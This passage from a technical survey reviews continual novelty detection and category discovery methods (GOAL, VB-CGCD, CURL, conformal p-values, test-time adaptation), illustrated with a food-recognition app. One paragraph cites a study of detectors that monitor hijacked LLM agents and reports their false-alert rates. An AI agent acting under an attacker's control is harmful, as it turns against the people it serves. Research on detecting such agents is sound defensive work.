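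GOAL requires K, the total number of classes it will ever learn, before it starts. Confident samples also often belong to old classes, and the description includes no step that removes these samples from the selection before the alignment. Most samples in each benchmark pool come from new classes, which may limit the harm.

The fixed directions raise average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.6% to 72.1%. Accuracy rises from 79.9% to 83.2% on the originally labelled classes and from 47.5% to 54.0% on discovered classes.

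### Postponing the decision

*Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* deals with borderline photos. It compares the top two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, through

D = (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

and treats a value below about 0.15 as a sign that the model can't decide. Disagreement between two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, is another sign. (The paper is inconsistent about whether one sign is enough.)

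Suppose a photo gets 42% for pizza and 40% for khachapuri, so D is 0.05. Ordinary pseudo-labelling would call it pizza. This method creates a temporary virtual category for the photo and trains on the loss

log Σ_{i not a candidate} exp(l_i − l_v)

where l_v is the logit of the virtual category and l_i that of class i. Minimising it pushes the photo away from ramen and sushi. It leaves pizza and khachapuri out of the sum, so the photo doesn't yet have to move towards one and away from the other.

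This can only help with photos the model is unsure about. A khachapuri photo that both networks rate 94% likely to be pizza never enters a virtual category. The measured benefit is also small. Added to Happy, virtual categories raise average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.0% to 70.0% and leave TinyImageNet almost unchanged (63.2% and 63.1%). A second component, which pulls each photo towards its neighbours and their neighbours in feature space, raises accuracy to 71.3% on CIFAR-100 and 64.4% on TinyImageNet.

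### Results on the shared benchmark

On CIFAR-100, the model is first trained on 50 labelled classes, then each of five unlabelled sessions introduces 10 new ones. The table gives test accuracy after the first and last sessions. All methods are given the number of new classes.

| Method | Old, session 1 | New, session 1 | Old, session 5 | New, session 5 | All, session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
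| SimGCD | 86.4 | 8.0 | 47.9 | 4.6 | 43.5 |
| GM | 79.8 | 60.5 | 54.7 | 48.4 | 54.1 |
| MetaGCD | 83.6 | 38.7 | 58.5 | 31.6 | 55.8 |
| Happy | 85.3 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 |
| Virtual categories | 83.6 | 81.5 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| GOAL | 86.4 | 65.1 | see below | see below | 61.5 |
| VB-CGCD | 89.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 75.7 | 81.2 |

GOAL reports 79.2% for "old" classes and 43.8% for "new" classes after session 5, but these figures can't be compared with the others. GOAL's overall figure is exactly halfway between the two, which is consistent with "old" meaning the 50 labelled classes and "new" meaning all 50 discovered since. For Happy, "new" means only the latest 10.

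The same change of definition explains most of GOAL's reported advantage in forgetting. Han and colleagues report a forgetting rate of 11.8 points for GOAL on CIFAR-100, against 29.4 for Happy. GOAL's figure is the drop in accuracy on the labelled classes, but Happy's compares accuracy on the 50 labelled classes with accuracy on all 90 old classes at the end. Ma and colleagues also measured forgetting on the labelled classes and got 11.2 for Happy, slightly better than GOAL.

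The virtual-category results mix the two definitions. Sessions 2 to 4 match GOAL's definition and session 5 matches Happy's, so an average over the sessions is of little use for judging old and new classes separately.

Differences of one or two points between these methods are also smaller than the differences between runs of the same method. Dai and Chauhan reran Happy and got 76.3% on new classes in the first session, 20 points more than Ma and colleagues report. On TinyImageNet, the virtual-category method averages 64.4%, which is higher than the Happy results in the virtual-category paper but lower than the 65.6% that Ma and colleagues report for Happy.

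VB-CGCD's lead of about 20 points is much too large for such explanations. Neither GOAL nor the virtual-category paper compares against it, although both came later. VB-CGCD also stays ahead when any one component is removed. Without the initial fine-tuning, for example, it still reaches 73.5%. All its versions use a backbone that doesn't change between sessions, whereas Happy and GOAL keep training the last block of theirs. A frozen backbone keeps the stored class descriptions valid, so it may account for much of the lead, but no version with a changing backbone was tested.

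With ten sessions of five new classes each, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 57.8% for Happy, 63.1% for GOAL and 79.3% for VB-CGCD. Happy's new-class accuracy varies widely, from 87.2% in the first session to 24.4% in the seventh and 54.8% in the ninth. Dai and Chauhan also ran a test that started with only 10 labelled classes and had nine sessions. VB-CGCD finished at 74.7% and Happy at 36.2%, so Happy depends far more on starting with many labelled classes.

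### How many new classes are there?

Most of these results assume that someone tells the model how many new classes each pool contains. When nobody does, Happy and VB-CGCD both use the silhouette score. For one sample, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The methods try different numbers of clusters and keep the number with the highest average score.

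Suppose a khachapuri photo has a = 2 and b = 5, for a score of 0.6. If the algorithm splits khachapuri into whole breads and slices, a might fall to 1.8, but the nearest other cluster is now the other khachapuri cluster, so b might fall to 2.4 and the score to 0.25. If it merges khachapuri with khinkali instead, a might rise to 4 and b to 6, for a score of 0.33. The correct number of clusters scores highest because the two dishes form compact, well-separated groups. If whole breads and slices looked very different, the split might score highest.

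Splitting a new class or merging two lowers new-class accuracy. Outputs and classes are matched one to one, so if 400 khachapuri photos are split into groups of 240 and 160, at most 60% count as correct. If khachapuri and khinkali share an output, one of them scores zero. The mistake also persists, because the app treats the extra or merged class as old from the next session on.

The table compares average accuracy over five sessions on CIFAR-100 with a known and an estimated number.

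| Method | Old, known | Old, estimated | New, known | New, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 71.8 | 72.4 | 51.4 | 45.7 |
| VB-CGCD | 85.2 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 60.3 |

Accuracy falls mostly on new classes. VB-CGCD loses almost 19 points on them, though it remains well ahead of Happy. Final overall accuracy hardly changes on TinyImageNet but falls by 12 points on CUB, where new-class accuracy in the last session drops from 54.4% to 25.6%.

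Kim, Suh and colleagues use affinity propagation, a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself, so they don't need a separate estimate. They run it only on the samples split off as new, so a group of misplaced ramen photos could become an extra class.

### How much of the pool is old?

The pools in C-GCD benchmarks contain far fewer old samples than those in the Intel experiments. On CIFAR-100, each old class supplies 25 images per session and each new class supplies 400. The first pool therefore holds 1,250 old images and 4,000 new ones. By the fifth session, the 90 old classes supply only 2,250 images.

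| Experiment | Old samples per new sample |
|---|---|
| C-GCD on CIFAR-100, five sessions | 0.3 rising to 0.6 |
| C-GCD on CIFAR-100, ten sessions | 0.6 rising to 1.2 |
| Proxy-anchor method | about 0.8 |
| C-GCD on CUB, five sessions | 1.0 rising to 1.8 |
| COUQ, CONCLAD and CUAL | 2 |
| incDFM, test of mixing ratios | 1 to 4 |

The benchmark is a lenient test of detection because most images in the pool are new. Clustering has plenty of examples of each new class, and a few misplaced old images do little harm among 400 correct ones. Ma and colleagues kept the number of old images small to make the benchmark a demanding test of forgetting. They argue that if every old class came back with plenty of images, the model would hardly forget anything and the task would lose its continual character.

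The C-GCD pools' imbalance per class is less artificial than their overall ratio of old to new samples. In the food app's pool, 2,000 old photos spread over 50 known dishes make 40 per dish, compared with 1,000 of khachapuri. But the old photos outnumber the new ones two to one, which isn't true of any C-GCD pool in the table.

The available results give little evidence of how these methods handle larger ratios of old to new samples. VB-CGCD loses only 2 points on CIFAR-100 when ten sessions replace five, which roughly doubles the ratio. But each session also has fewer new classes to tell apart, which makes clustering easier. On CUB, where old images make up at least half of every pool, Dai and Chauhan put the accuracy of separating new samples from old at about 65%, compared with about 95% on the other datasets. CUB's classes are also small and look alike, so the ratio may not be the cause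 of the lower accuracy.

Happy could have particular trouble with pools that contain mostly old classes. If 98% of uploads show known dishes, a term that pulls the new classes' total probability towards half would encourage the app to assign photos of ramen, a known dish, to new classes.

These results can't be compared directly with Intel's incDFM and COUQ, because the result tables for Happy, VB-CGCD, GOAL and virtual categories include neither method. Comparing published numbers across papers isn't reliable either, because the Intel experiments group CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes and COUQ's accuracy figures rely on some human labels. COUQ's detection results are AUROC values, and matching them would require a novelty score for every sample. Happy's 10% measures only how often new images are mistaken for old ones, not the reverse error.

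## What if nobody announces that new data have arrived?

Most of the methods so far, including those for C-GCD, receive their data in announced batches. A deployed food app would more likely get its photos one at a time, with the first photo of khachapuri mixed in with photos of ramen. The app would have to decide whether the stream has changed, which photos show new dishes, and when it has enough photos of a new dish to create a class.

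### A changed batch doesn't reveal its new photos

Suppose the app gives each photo a novelty score, and the average over 100 photos is normally 1.0. Today it is 1.8. Perhaps 20 photos show a new dish, khachapuri, and score 5 each, while the other 80 score 1 as usual. But the average would also be 1.8 if there were no new dishes and a new phone camera had raised every score to 1.8. A test on the average would raise the same alarm in both cases. Even in the first case, if the app learned the whole batch as a new dish, 80% of its training photos would show known dishes.

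Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, describe a change detector that uses only a model's own predictions. It compares the current network with the version saved after the previous task. On the data that the current network is learning, the two versions disagree, because only one of them has trained on it. On data from yet another task, neither has trained, so their predictions tend to be similar. For each image i, the detector computes

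d_i = (m_new,i − m_old,i)²

where m_new,i and m_old,i are the two predictions. A sudden fall in d suggests a new task. To judge whether a fall is large enough, the detector compares each small batch with the one before it, using Welch's t-test:

t = (d̄_before − d̄_now) / √(s²_before/n_before + s²_now/n_now)

Here d̄ is a batch's average, s² its variance and n its number of images. If the network has several outputs, the detector averages t over them.

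Pan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks of Permuted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are scrambled differently for each task. The detector found every change and made no mistakes at any threshold between about 0.9 and 1.8. The test was easy, because all 128 images in a batch changed at once. It also contained no new classes, since every task has the same ten digits. The detector was picking up a change in appearance, which in the food app would be drift.

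A class that arrives gradually is much harder for this kind of test to detect. Suppose d averages 0.4 on familiar photos and 0.1 on khachapuri, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each. If one batch of 128 photos is all familiar and the next is all khachapuri, t is 12. If khachapuri's share instead rises by 5 percentage points per batch, t stays at about 0.5 to 0.6, apart from chance fluctuations, although the stream changes completely within 20 batches. The small changes don't accumulate in t because the test compares each batch only with the one before it. And if khachapuri settles at a steady 10% of uploads, there is no further change to detect, even if the app hasn't learned the dish.

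### Learning a group as new and checking for confusion

Khare, Cao and Rehg (2021), in *Unsupervised Class-Incremental Learning through Confusion*, find out whether a group of images is new by training on it as if it were. The method, iLAP, works as follows:

1. Copy the model and give every image in the group a new label, such as 51.
2. Train the copy on these images together with stored images of the known classes.
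3. Measure how far accuracy has fallen on held-out images of each known class.
4. If one class has lost more than 60% of its accuracy, treat the group as more images of that class. Otherwise, keep the new label.

If the group shows ramen, the copy has to learn two labels for the same dish, and its accuracy on ramen drops sharply. Accuracy should fall much less on pizza if the group shows khachapuri, because the copy can learn to tell the two apart. When a new class looks much like an old one, this method has an advantage over a fixed distance threshold because training can find features that separate them.

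Khare and colleagues use half as many stored images per class as incoming training images, so that the copy favours the new label. With equal numbers of stored and incoming ramen photos, the copy would favour neither label, and accuracy on ramen might fall by only half. On CIFAR-10, using fewer stored images raises AUROC from 69 to 93, compared with 87 for ODIN, the best competing detector.

The next table gives final accuracy. BiC receives all the labels, while IOLfCV decides what is new by a distance threshold.

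| Dataset | BiC, all labels | iLAP | IOLfCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.2 | 88.1 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 61.6 |
| CRIB (50 object classes) | 88.5 | 67.8 | 66.8 |

iLAP found 96.5 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 on average, and 45 of the 50 in CRIB.

These results depend on the strong assumption that every group contains a single class and that the model knows where each group begins and ends. The AUROC values are therefore for decisions about groups of 200 images, which are much easier than decisions about single images. Even softmax confidence, averaged over each group, reaches an AUROC of 95 on CIFAR-100. Pre-training on ImageNet probably helps too.

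The method would fail on a group that mixes new and known dishes. Suppose 200 photos include 67 of khachapuri, which is new to the app, and 133 of known dishes. If the 133 are spread evenly over 50 dishes, each dish has only two or three photos, so no dish loses much accuracy and the app learns all 200 photos as one new dish. If all 133 show ramen, accuracy on ramen drops sharply and the app files the khachapuri under ramen.

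### Holding samples back

Other methods don't need new groups of data to be announced. They store unfamiliar samples in a buffer and expand the model once the buffer is full. *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Rao, Visin and colleagues, 2019) introduces CURL, which models images with a mixture of components, each ideally covering one kind of image. CURL adds an image to the buffer if its likelihood under the model is below a threshold. When the buffer reaches a set size, CURL copies the component that best fits the buffered images and trains the copy on them.

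CURL doesn't check whether the buffered images belong together. Rao and colleagues found that some buffers held several digits, while others held unusual examples of a digit that CURL had already learned, such as curly twos. The number of components also depends heavily on the threshold, ranging from 12 to 71 on the ten MNIST digits. *Deep Bayesian Unsupervised Lifelong Learning* (2021) calls this tendency to create too many clusters a major drawback. CURL's accuracy measure hardly penalises extra components, because it labels each one with its most common digit, so two components for the same digit can both count as correct.

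CURL also benefits from knowing the boundaries. To limit forgetting, it trains on images generated by a saved copy of itself. Its accuracy on MNIST was 77.7% when it saved a copy exactly at each switch from one digit to the next, and 49.1% when it saved ten times as often. Saving just before each expansion, which requires no outside information, gave 57.8%. That recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, although Rao and colleagues write that it largely recovers the lost performance.

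When new digits arrived gradually, accuracy without boundary information was higher, at 64.9%. Gradual arrival is less of a problem for CURL than for a test that compares neighbouring batches, because CURL scores each image separately. The number of components also rose from 35 to 50, which can by itself raise accuracy. But the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which doesn't use the component assignments, fell from 12.1% to 9.9%, so some of the improvement is probably real.

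*A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Lee, Ha and colleagues, 2020) presents CN-DPM, which uses a similar buffer. Each of its experts has a classifier and a separate network that estimates how typical an image is of that expert's data. Samples that fit no expert well go into a buffer that holds 500 or 1,000 samples, and when the buffer is full, it becomes the training set for a new expert. CN-DPM needs class labels, and it assumes that everything in the buffer belongs to one expert. That is reasonable if similar data arrive together, but not if images of ten new dishes trickle in over the same period.

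On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, CN-DPM reached 20.1% accuracy, compared with 10.0% for plain replay. Its classifiers forgot almost nothing and were right 55% of the time when given the correct expert, but the model picked the correct expert for only 31% of images. So CN-DPM could train without task boundaries, but it still had the familiar problem of predicting which task an image belongs to. Lee and colleagues also tuned the setting that controls growth so that CN-DPM created exactly 20 experts, which would be impossible in deployment unless the number of tasks were known.

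*Unsupervised Progressive Learning and the STAM Architecture* (Smith, Baer and colleagues, 2019) introduces STAM, which deals with stray samples by making new entries temporary. STAM cuts images into patches and compares each patch with stored typical patches. If the distance to the nearest one exceeds the 95th percentile of recent distances, STAM stores the patch in a short-term memory of limited size. A patch moves to long-term memory once later input has matched it often enough, while new arrivals push out patches that haven't been matched recently. Requiring repeated matches is essential because, as with incDFM's stopping rule, about 5% of familiar input will exceed such a threshold. However, STAM learns parts of images rather than whole classes, and needs some labelled examples to connect the parts to class names. In its main tests, each phase contained two new classes and no old ones.

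Methods for data streams also use buffers, and often check their contents explicitly. ECSMiner (2011) looks for buffered samples that are closer to one another than to any known class. MINAS (2016) clusters its buffer and accepts only clusters that are compact and large enough. It can treat a cluster near a known class as an extension of that class, which offers some protection against drift. SENCForest (2017) uses random trees to find samples outside the known regions, and updates the trees once its buffer is full.

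*Learning Adaptive Embedding Considering Incremental Class* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presents CILF, a neural version of this approach. CILF processes the stream in time windows, each of which may contain several new classes or none. It clusters the samples, starting with the easiest, and a human labels those CILF considers new before the model trains on them. Yang and colleagues chose human labels to stop labelling errors from accumulating, so the method again relies partly on the oracle.

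### How long should the app wait?

Suppose the food app receives 100 photos of known dishes a day and flags 5% of them as new by mistake. If it creates a class whenever its buffer holds 50 photos, it will create a false class every ten days even if users upload no new dishes. If they also upload two khachapuri photos a day and the app flags 90% of these, the buffer fills in about a week. It then holds 13 photos of khachapuri and 37 of known dishes.

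Suppose the app instead waits for a certain number of similar flagged photos, and deletes flagged photos after 30 days. The mistakes are spread evenly over 50 known dishes, so each dish collects an average of three false flags a month. If the mistakes are independent, a Poisson distribution gives the expected number of dishes that reach the threshold by chance.

| Similar photos required | Known dishes learned again in the first 30 days | Average wait for khachapuri, two photos a day | Average wait for a dish uploaded every three days |
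|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.2 | 2.8 days | 17 days |
| 8 | 0.6 | 4.4 days | 27 days |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5.6 days | 33 days |

Requiring ten photos instead of five nearly eliminates false classes and delays learning khachapuri by only three days. But the rarer dish now takes more than 30 days to reach the required number, and the app keeps photos for only 30 days, so it may take months to learn that dish. Keeping photos longer would help, but false flags would also accumulate.

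In practice, mistakes aren't independent. As with incDFM's first picks, a run of dimly lit ramen photos could all pass the test, so waiting for more photos protects against scattered errors but not against drift.

### Deciding at once

In on-the-fly category discovery, as *PACO* (2026) describes it, the model must process each sample on arrival, without access to future data or a second pass. After training on labelled classes, the model assigns each incoming sample to an existing category or a new one, so a single unusual photo can create a class.

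Early methods turned each image's features into a short string of bits and started a new category when no stored string was close enough. Small differences between images of one class can flip some bits, so one class may split into many. *TALON* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem category explosion. On CUB, which has 200 bird species, the SMILE method created 924 categories with 16 bits and 2,910 with 64. A later method, PHE, created 318 with 16 bits.

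TALON keeps the full features. It assigns each image to the category with the most similar average features, or starts a new category if the similarity is below a fixed threshold. It does this immediately, but updates the averages and the network after every 64 images.

Gu, Teng and He (2026), in *DP-BOA*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison of probabilities. For an image with features z, each existing category k and the option of a new category get the values

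existing: n_k · p(z | images in k)

new: α · p(z | typical category)

and the highest value wins. Here n_k is the number of images in category k, and α sets how readily the method creates categories. The distribution for a typical category comes from the labelled classes.

For example, suppose α is 1, the app has 200 ramen photos, and a khachapuri photo has a density of 0.00002 under ramen and 0.01 under a typical category. Ramen scores 200 × 0.00002 = 0.004 and a new category scores 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the app creates a class. If a second, similar photo has a density of 0.03 under the new class, it joins that class. With 2,000 ramen photos, ramen would have scored 0.04, and the app would have labeled the first photo as ramen. A high mixing ratio could therefore make the app miss new classes, at least in borderline cases. Such cases may be rare, because changing α by a factor of a million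 altered overall accuracy by at most 3.1 points on three datasets.

DP-BOA also updates each category's average and spread after every image. Without these updates, its accuracy on new classes in CUB falls from 51.6% to 27.0%. TALON gains less from learning during the stream. Switching off all its updates raises overall accuracy by 0.2 points on CUB and lowers it by 4.5 points on Stanford Cars, a set of car photos.

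The table compares the methods with the same pre-trained backbone. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CUB, old | CUB, new | CIFAR-100, old | CIFAR-100, new | ImageNet-100, old | ImageNet-100, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 50.9 | 22.9 | 61.5 | 31.7 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| PHE | 55.8 | 27.0 | 72.1 | 27.9 | 80.2 | 10.9 |
| TALON | 63.5 | 33.6 | 77.4 | 39.3 | 92.0 | 63.4 |
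| DP-BOA | 57.2 | 51.6 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 75.8 | 12.7 |

No method is best on every dataset. DP-BOA leads by 18 points on new bird species, and TALON leads by about 50 on new ImageNet classes. Gu and colleagues don't compare against TALON, and their results for PHE differ from those of Wu and colleagues, who report 34.1% accuracy on new ImageNet-100 classes. *Generate, Refine, and Encode* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) prepares the model with artificial images of possible new classes. Gu and colleagues report that combining this with PHE gives 36.5% accuracy on new CUB classes.

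DP-BOA created 175 categories on CUB and 177 on Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes. TALON created 153 and 299, but with a different backbone. The total can be close to the true number even when the categories are wrong, because splitting some classes can offset merging others.

These streams mix old and new classes, with about two old images per new one on CIFAR-100 and one old image per two new ones on CUB, judging from the overall accuracies. Gu and colleagues also tested streams in which images of the same class arrive in runs of up to ten, as they might when a user photographs one meal several times. DP-BOA's accuracy on new classes fell from 51.6% to 47.3% on CUB but rose from 19.7% to 24.2% on Stanford Cars, so it doesn't seem to need a thoroughly shuffled stream. The test did not cover slow drift in old classes or ratios such as 49 old photos per new one.

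The benchmark also requires on-the-fly methods to give every photo a category as it arrives, so their scores don't show how much accuracy they would gain by waiting. An app could instead tell a user straight away that it doesn't recognise a dish, keep the photo in a buffer, and create a class only when similar photos arrive.

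## What does this mean for models that keep adapting after deployment?

Suppose the food app receives 1,000 photos, of which 100 show new dishes. Its detector flags 95 of these, but also flags 90 of the 900 photos of known dishes. If the app learns from all 185 flagged photos, almost half of its training photos show dishes it already knows. If the novelty scores for new and known dishes follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 98%, about the same as incDFM's on CIFAR-10. If only 20 of the 1,000 photos showed new dishes, the same detector would flag 19 of them and 98 photos of known dishes.

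A high AUROC therefore isn't enough to show that the app can safely update itself. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example with detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of 88%. When 2% of runs were attacks, a threshold meant to catch 80% of them produced 12 false alerts for every true one. A detector with an AUROC of 94% produced about three false alerts for every true one, but it caught only 68% of the attacks. The results also depended on which harmless runs were in the data, because the detectors flagged some kinds more often than others. Similarly, the food app's detector would probably do worse in a month with many flatbreads than in a month with many soups.

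### Choosing a threshold without new samples

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each collection of unfamiliar images. A deployed model needs a single threshold, chosen before anyone knows what will arrive. There are usually no new-class samples for tuning it, but held-out samples of old classes are enough to control false alarms.

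The method that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse works with any novelty score. It compares a sample x with n held-out old samples and computes

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out samples that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

If the app has 99 held-out photos and two of them score at least as high as a new upload, the upload's p-value is 0.03. A photo of a known dish has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less, however good or bad the detector is.

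A 5% false-alarm rate would flag 45 of the 900 old photos. To limit the share of old photos among the flagged ones, Bates and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values in the pool, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the k samples with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flagged samples are old. With α at 10% and plenty of held-out photos, the detector in the example would flag about 76 photos, 69 new and 7 old. The app would miss 26 new photos that the 5% threshold catches, but its training data would be much cleaner.

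This procedure also behaves better than incDFM's stopping rule when a pool contains no new classes, because it then has at most a 10% chance of flagging anything.

Detecting a rare new class requires many held-out samples. Flagging just three photos in a pool of 1,000 requires all three to have p-values of 0.0003 or less, which is only possible with at least 3,333 held-out photos. With 99 held-out photos, no p-value can fall below 0.01, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 photos reach that minimum. This is a problem for a continual learner with a small replay store.

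The guarantee also holds only on average over possible held-out sets, so an app with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms every month. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of held-out sets, though these detect somewhat fewer samples from new classes. They also warn against carelessly combining the p-values to test whether a pool contains anything new, because the p-values all depend on the same held-out samples and so tend to be wrong together. If the pool is three times as large as the held-out set, a standard test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a real rate of about 20%.

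The method assumes that old samples in the pool are statistically interchangeable with the held-out ones (*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, 2026). Drift breaks this assumption, and a change in what people eat can break it too. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 1% of ramen photos and 9% of stew photos, so the false-alarm rate is 5% when both are equally common. If stew rises to 90% of uploads in winter, the rate rises to 8.2%. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) proposes a separate threshold for each class, although rare classes may have too few samples to set one.

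Errors in the held-out set can instead make the app flag too few new dishes. If the app collects held-out photos from uploads it judged to be familiar, the set may include a few unrecognised khinkali. Their high scores make later photos of new dishes look less unusual. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that labelling a small number of held-out samples and removing the outliers helps, but that the detector often still flags too few outliers.

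An older approach sets the confidence threshold using misclassified images of known classes as stand-ins for new ones. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), this threshold was always higher than the best value, so the detector flagged too many images as new. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged images, but not if the model trains on them.

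### Finding new network attacks

Intrusion detection is one of the few applications where researchers have tested continual novelty detection on realistic data. *CND-IDS* divides four collections of network traffic into four or five steps, each with its own types of attack. It sets aside 10% of the normal traffic as verified clean data and leaves the rest unlabelled and mixed with attacks. The system learns features from the mixed traffic and uses PCA to describe the clean traffic. Its average F1 score was 77% on attacks in the current step and 74% on attacks from later steps.

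These scores are probably optimistic, because they rely on Best-F, a rule that picks the threshold with the highest F1 score and normally requires knowing which traffic is an attack. The successor system, *ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026), sets the threshold from clean traffic alone, at two standard deviations above the average reconstruction error. On the same four collections, its F1 score for future attacks averages 56%, which is 18 points lower. The two systems also differ in how they train and prepare the data, so the threshold may not explain the whole drop.

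If the errors follow a bell curve, this threshold flags about 2.3% of normal traffic. With one attack per 1,000 connections, there would be about 23 false alarms for each attack, even if the system catches every attack. Attacks make up 7% to 49% of the test data, so the reported F1 scores don't reflect performance when attacks are this rare.

Fuhrman and colleagues also tested what happens when normal traffic changes over time. Surprisingly, the average F1 score for future attacks across five collections was higher with this drift (57%) than without it (53%). Most of the increase came from one industrial collection, where the score rose from 54% to 82%. The score fell on three of the other four. The system gets a fresh sample of verified normal traffic at every step, which is in effect an oracle for the old class. The food app would need verified photos of its known dishes every month for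 the same help.

Intrusion detection is also easier than the food app's task in one respect, because these systems only separate normal traffic from attacks and never have to learn each kind of attack as a separate class.

### Learning from corrections

Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, studied what a model can learn if people check its novelty decisions. They kept a pre-trained object detector fixed and added a small network that decides whether each detected object belongs to a known class. After each session, the network learned from feedback that marked objects as known or unknown without naming them. They simulated this feedback with existing dataset labels, so it didn't include the mistakes tired or careless reviewers would make.

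Over five training sessions, FPR95 on unknown classes that never appeared in the feedback fell from 40.4% to 25.0% on one benchmark and from 65.6% to 41.5% on a larger one. The improvement depended on how the network used the feedback. An ordinary binary classifier improved by only 2.5 points on the first benchmark. The better method also trained the network to place known objects close together in feature space. So feedback on some unfamiliar objects can help a model recognise others as unfamiliar, although the list of known classes never grew in this study.

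### New class or changed old class?

In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right label for a given input stays the same, as when a dog wears a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when a fox appears and the model knows only cats and dogs.

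Novelty benchmarks don't reward a detector for distinguishing new classes from corruptions or changes of domain. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that they use the same yes-or-no test for all three. A detector can therefore score well by detecting a change of camera. Caldarella and colleagues found signs of this in VOS, a detector trained on artificial outliers. Its FPR95 was 49% when known and unknown objects came from different datasets and 82% when they came from the same one. For plain softmax confidence, the difference was much smaller (74% and 82%).

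Rios and colleagues assume that old classes don't drift, so once COUQ confidently classifies a sample as old, it stops using that sample to look for new classes. If restaurants gradually change how they serve ramen, the app's description of ramen won't change with it, and ordinary ramen will eventually look new. Updating the description with each month's ramen photos would help, but any khachapuri photos mistaken for ramen would then become part of it, making later khachapuri easier to mistake for ramen too.

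Comparing changes across dishes can help distinguish a new dish from a change in lighting. Dim light should shift photos of many dishes in a similar direction, while a new dish should add one separate group. This comparison wouldn't help if only ramen changed, say because a popular chain started serving it in black bowls, but a person could tell from a few photos that it was still ramen.

### Adapting to drift when unknown classes are present

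Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to unlabelled data after deployment, usually on the assumption that the inputs have changed but the classes haven't. Tent, a common method, adjusts the network's normalisation layers to reduce the entropy of its predictions. If the app gives a dim photo 60% for ramen and 40% for stew, Tent pushes the prediction towards ramen. That tends to help if the app is mostly right, but if the app gives a khachapuri photo 60% for pizza, Tent pushes that prediction towards pizza.

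*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptation on artificially corrupted images, half of them from unknown classes. Both tested UniEnt, which sorts the images into known and unknown, then lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on images it judges known and raises it on the rest. In the table, the unknown images are house numbers for the CIFAR rows and photos of similar-looking objects for ImageNet. Each cell gives accuracy on known classes, followed by AUROC.

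| Test | No adaptation | Tent | UniEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reset for each corruption (Li and Shelhamer) | 81.7 / 77.9 | 85.3 / 70.0 | 84.6 / 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10, no resets (Hu and colleagues) | 81.7 / 77.9 | 79.1 / 67.8 | 84.3 / 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100, no resets (Hu and colleagues) | 53.3 / 60.6 | 50.2 / 59.4 | 59.0 / 88.1 |
| ImageNet, no resets (Li and Shelhamer) | 18.2 / 43.5 | 5.6 / 42.7 | 35.5 / 50.1 |

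Adapting on unknown classes can lower accuracy on known ones, but it doesn't always. On CIFAR-10, Tent improves accuracy if the model is reset before each type of corruption, and lowers it if the model keeps adapting. This suggests that bad updates accumulate, although the two results come from studies that also used different batch sizes. Unknown classes can't fully explain the ImageNet result, because Tent reached only 9.6% there even when every image belonged to a known class.

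Adaptation can also do more harm as the share of unknown images grows. In *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025), Tent's accuracy on known classes fell from 82% to 69% as the ratio of unknown to known images rose from 0.25 to 1.75. Accuracy without adaptation stayed near 82%. CoTTA, another adaptation method, fell only from 87% to 85%, so the harm depends heavily on the adaptation method.

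Unknown images do harm partly through batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using statistics from the whole batch. Khachapuri photos can therefore change how the app processes a ramen photo in the same batch. Layer normalisation treats each image separately. Li and Shelhamer tested SAR, a method that skips unreliable images. As the share of unknown images rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 18.4% in a network with batch normalisation but stayed between 54% and 56% in a vision transformer with layer normalisation. This is consistent with batch normalisation contributing to the drop, although the networks also differ in other ways.

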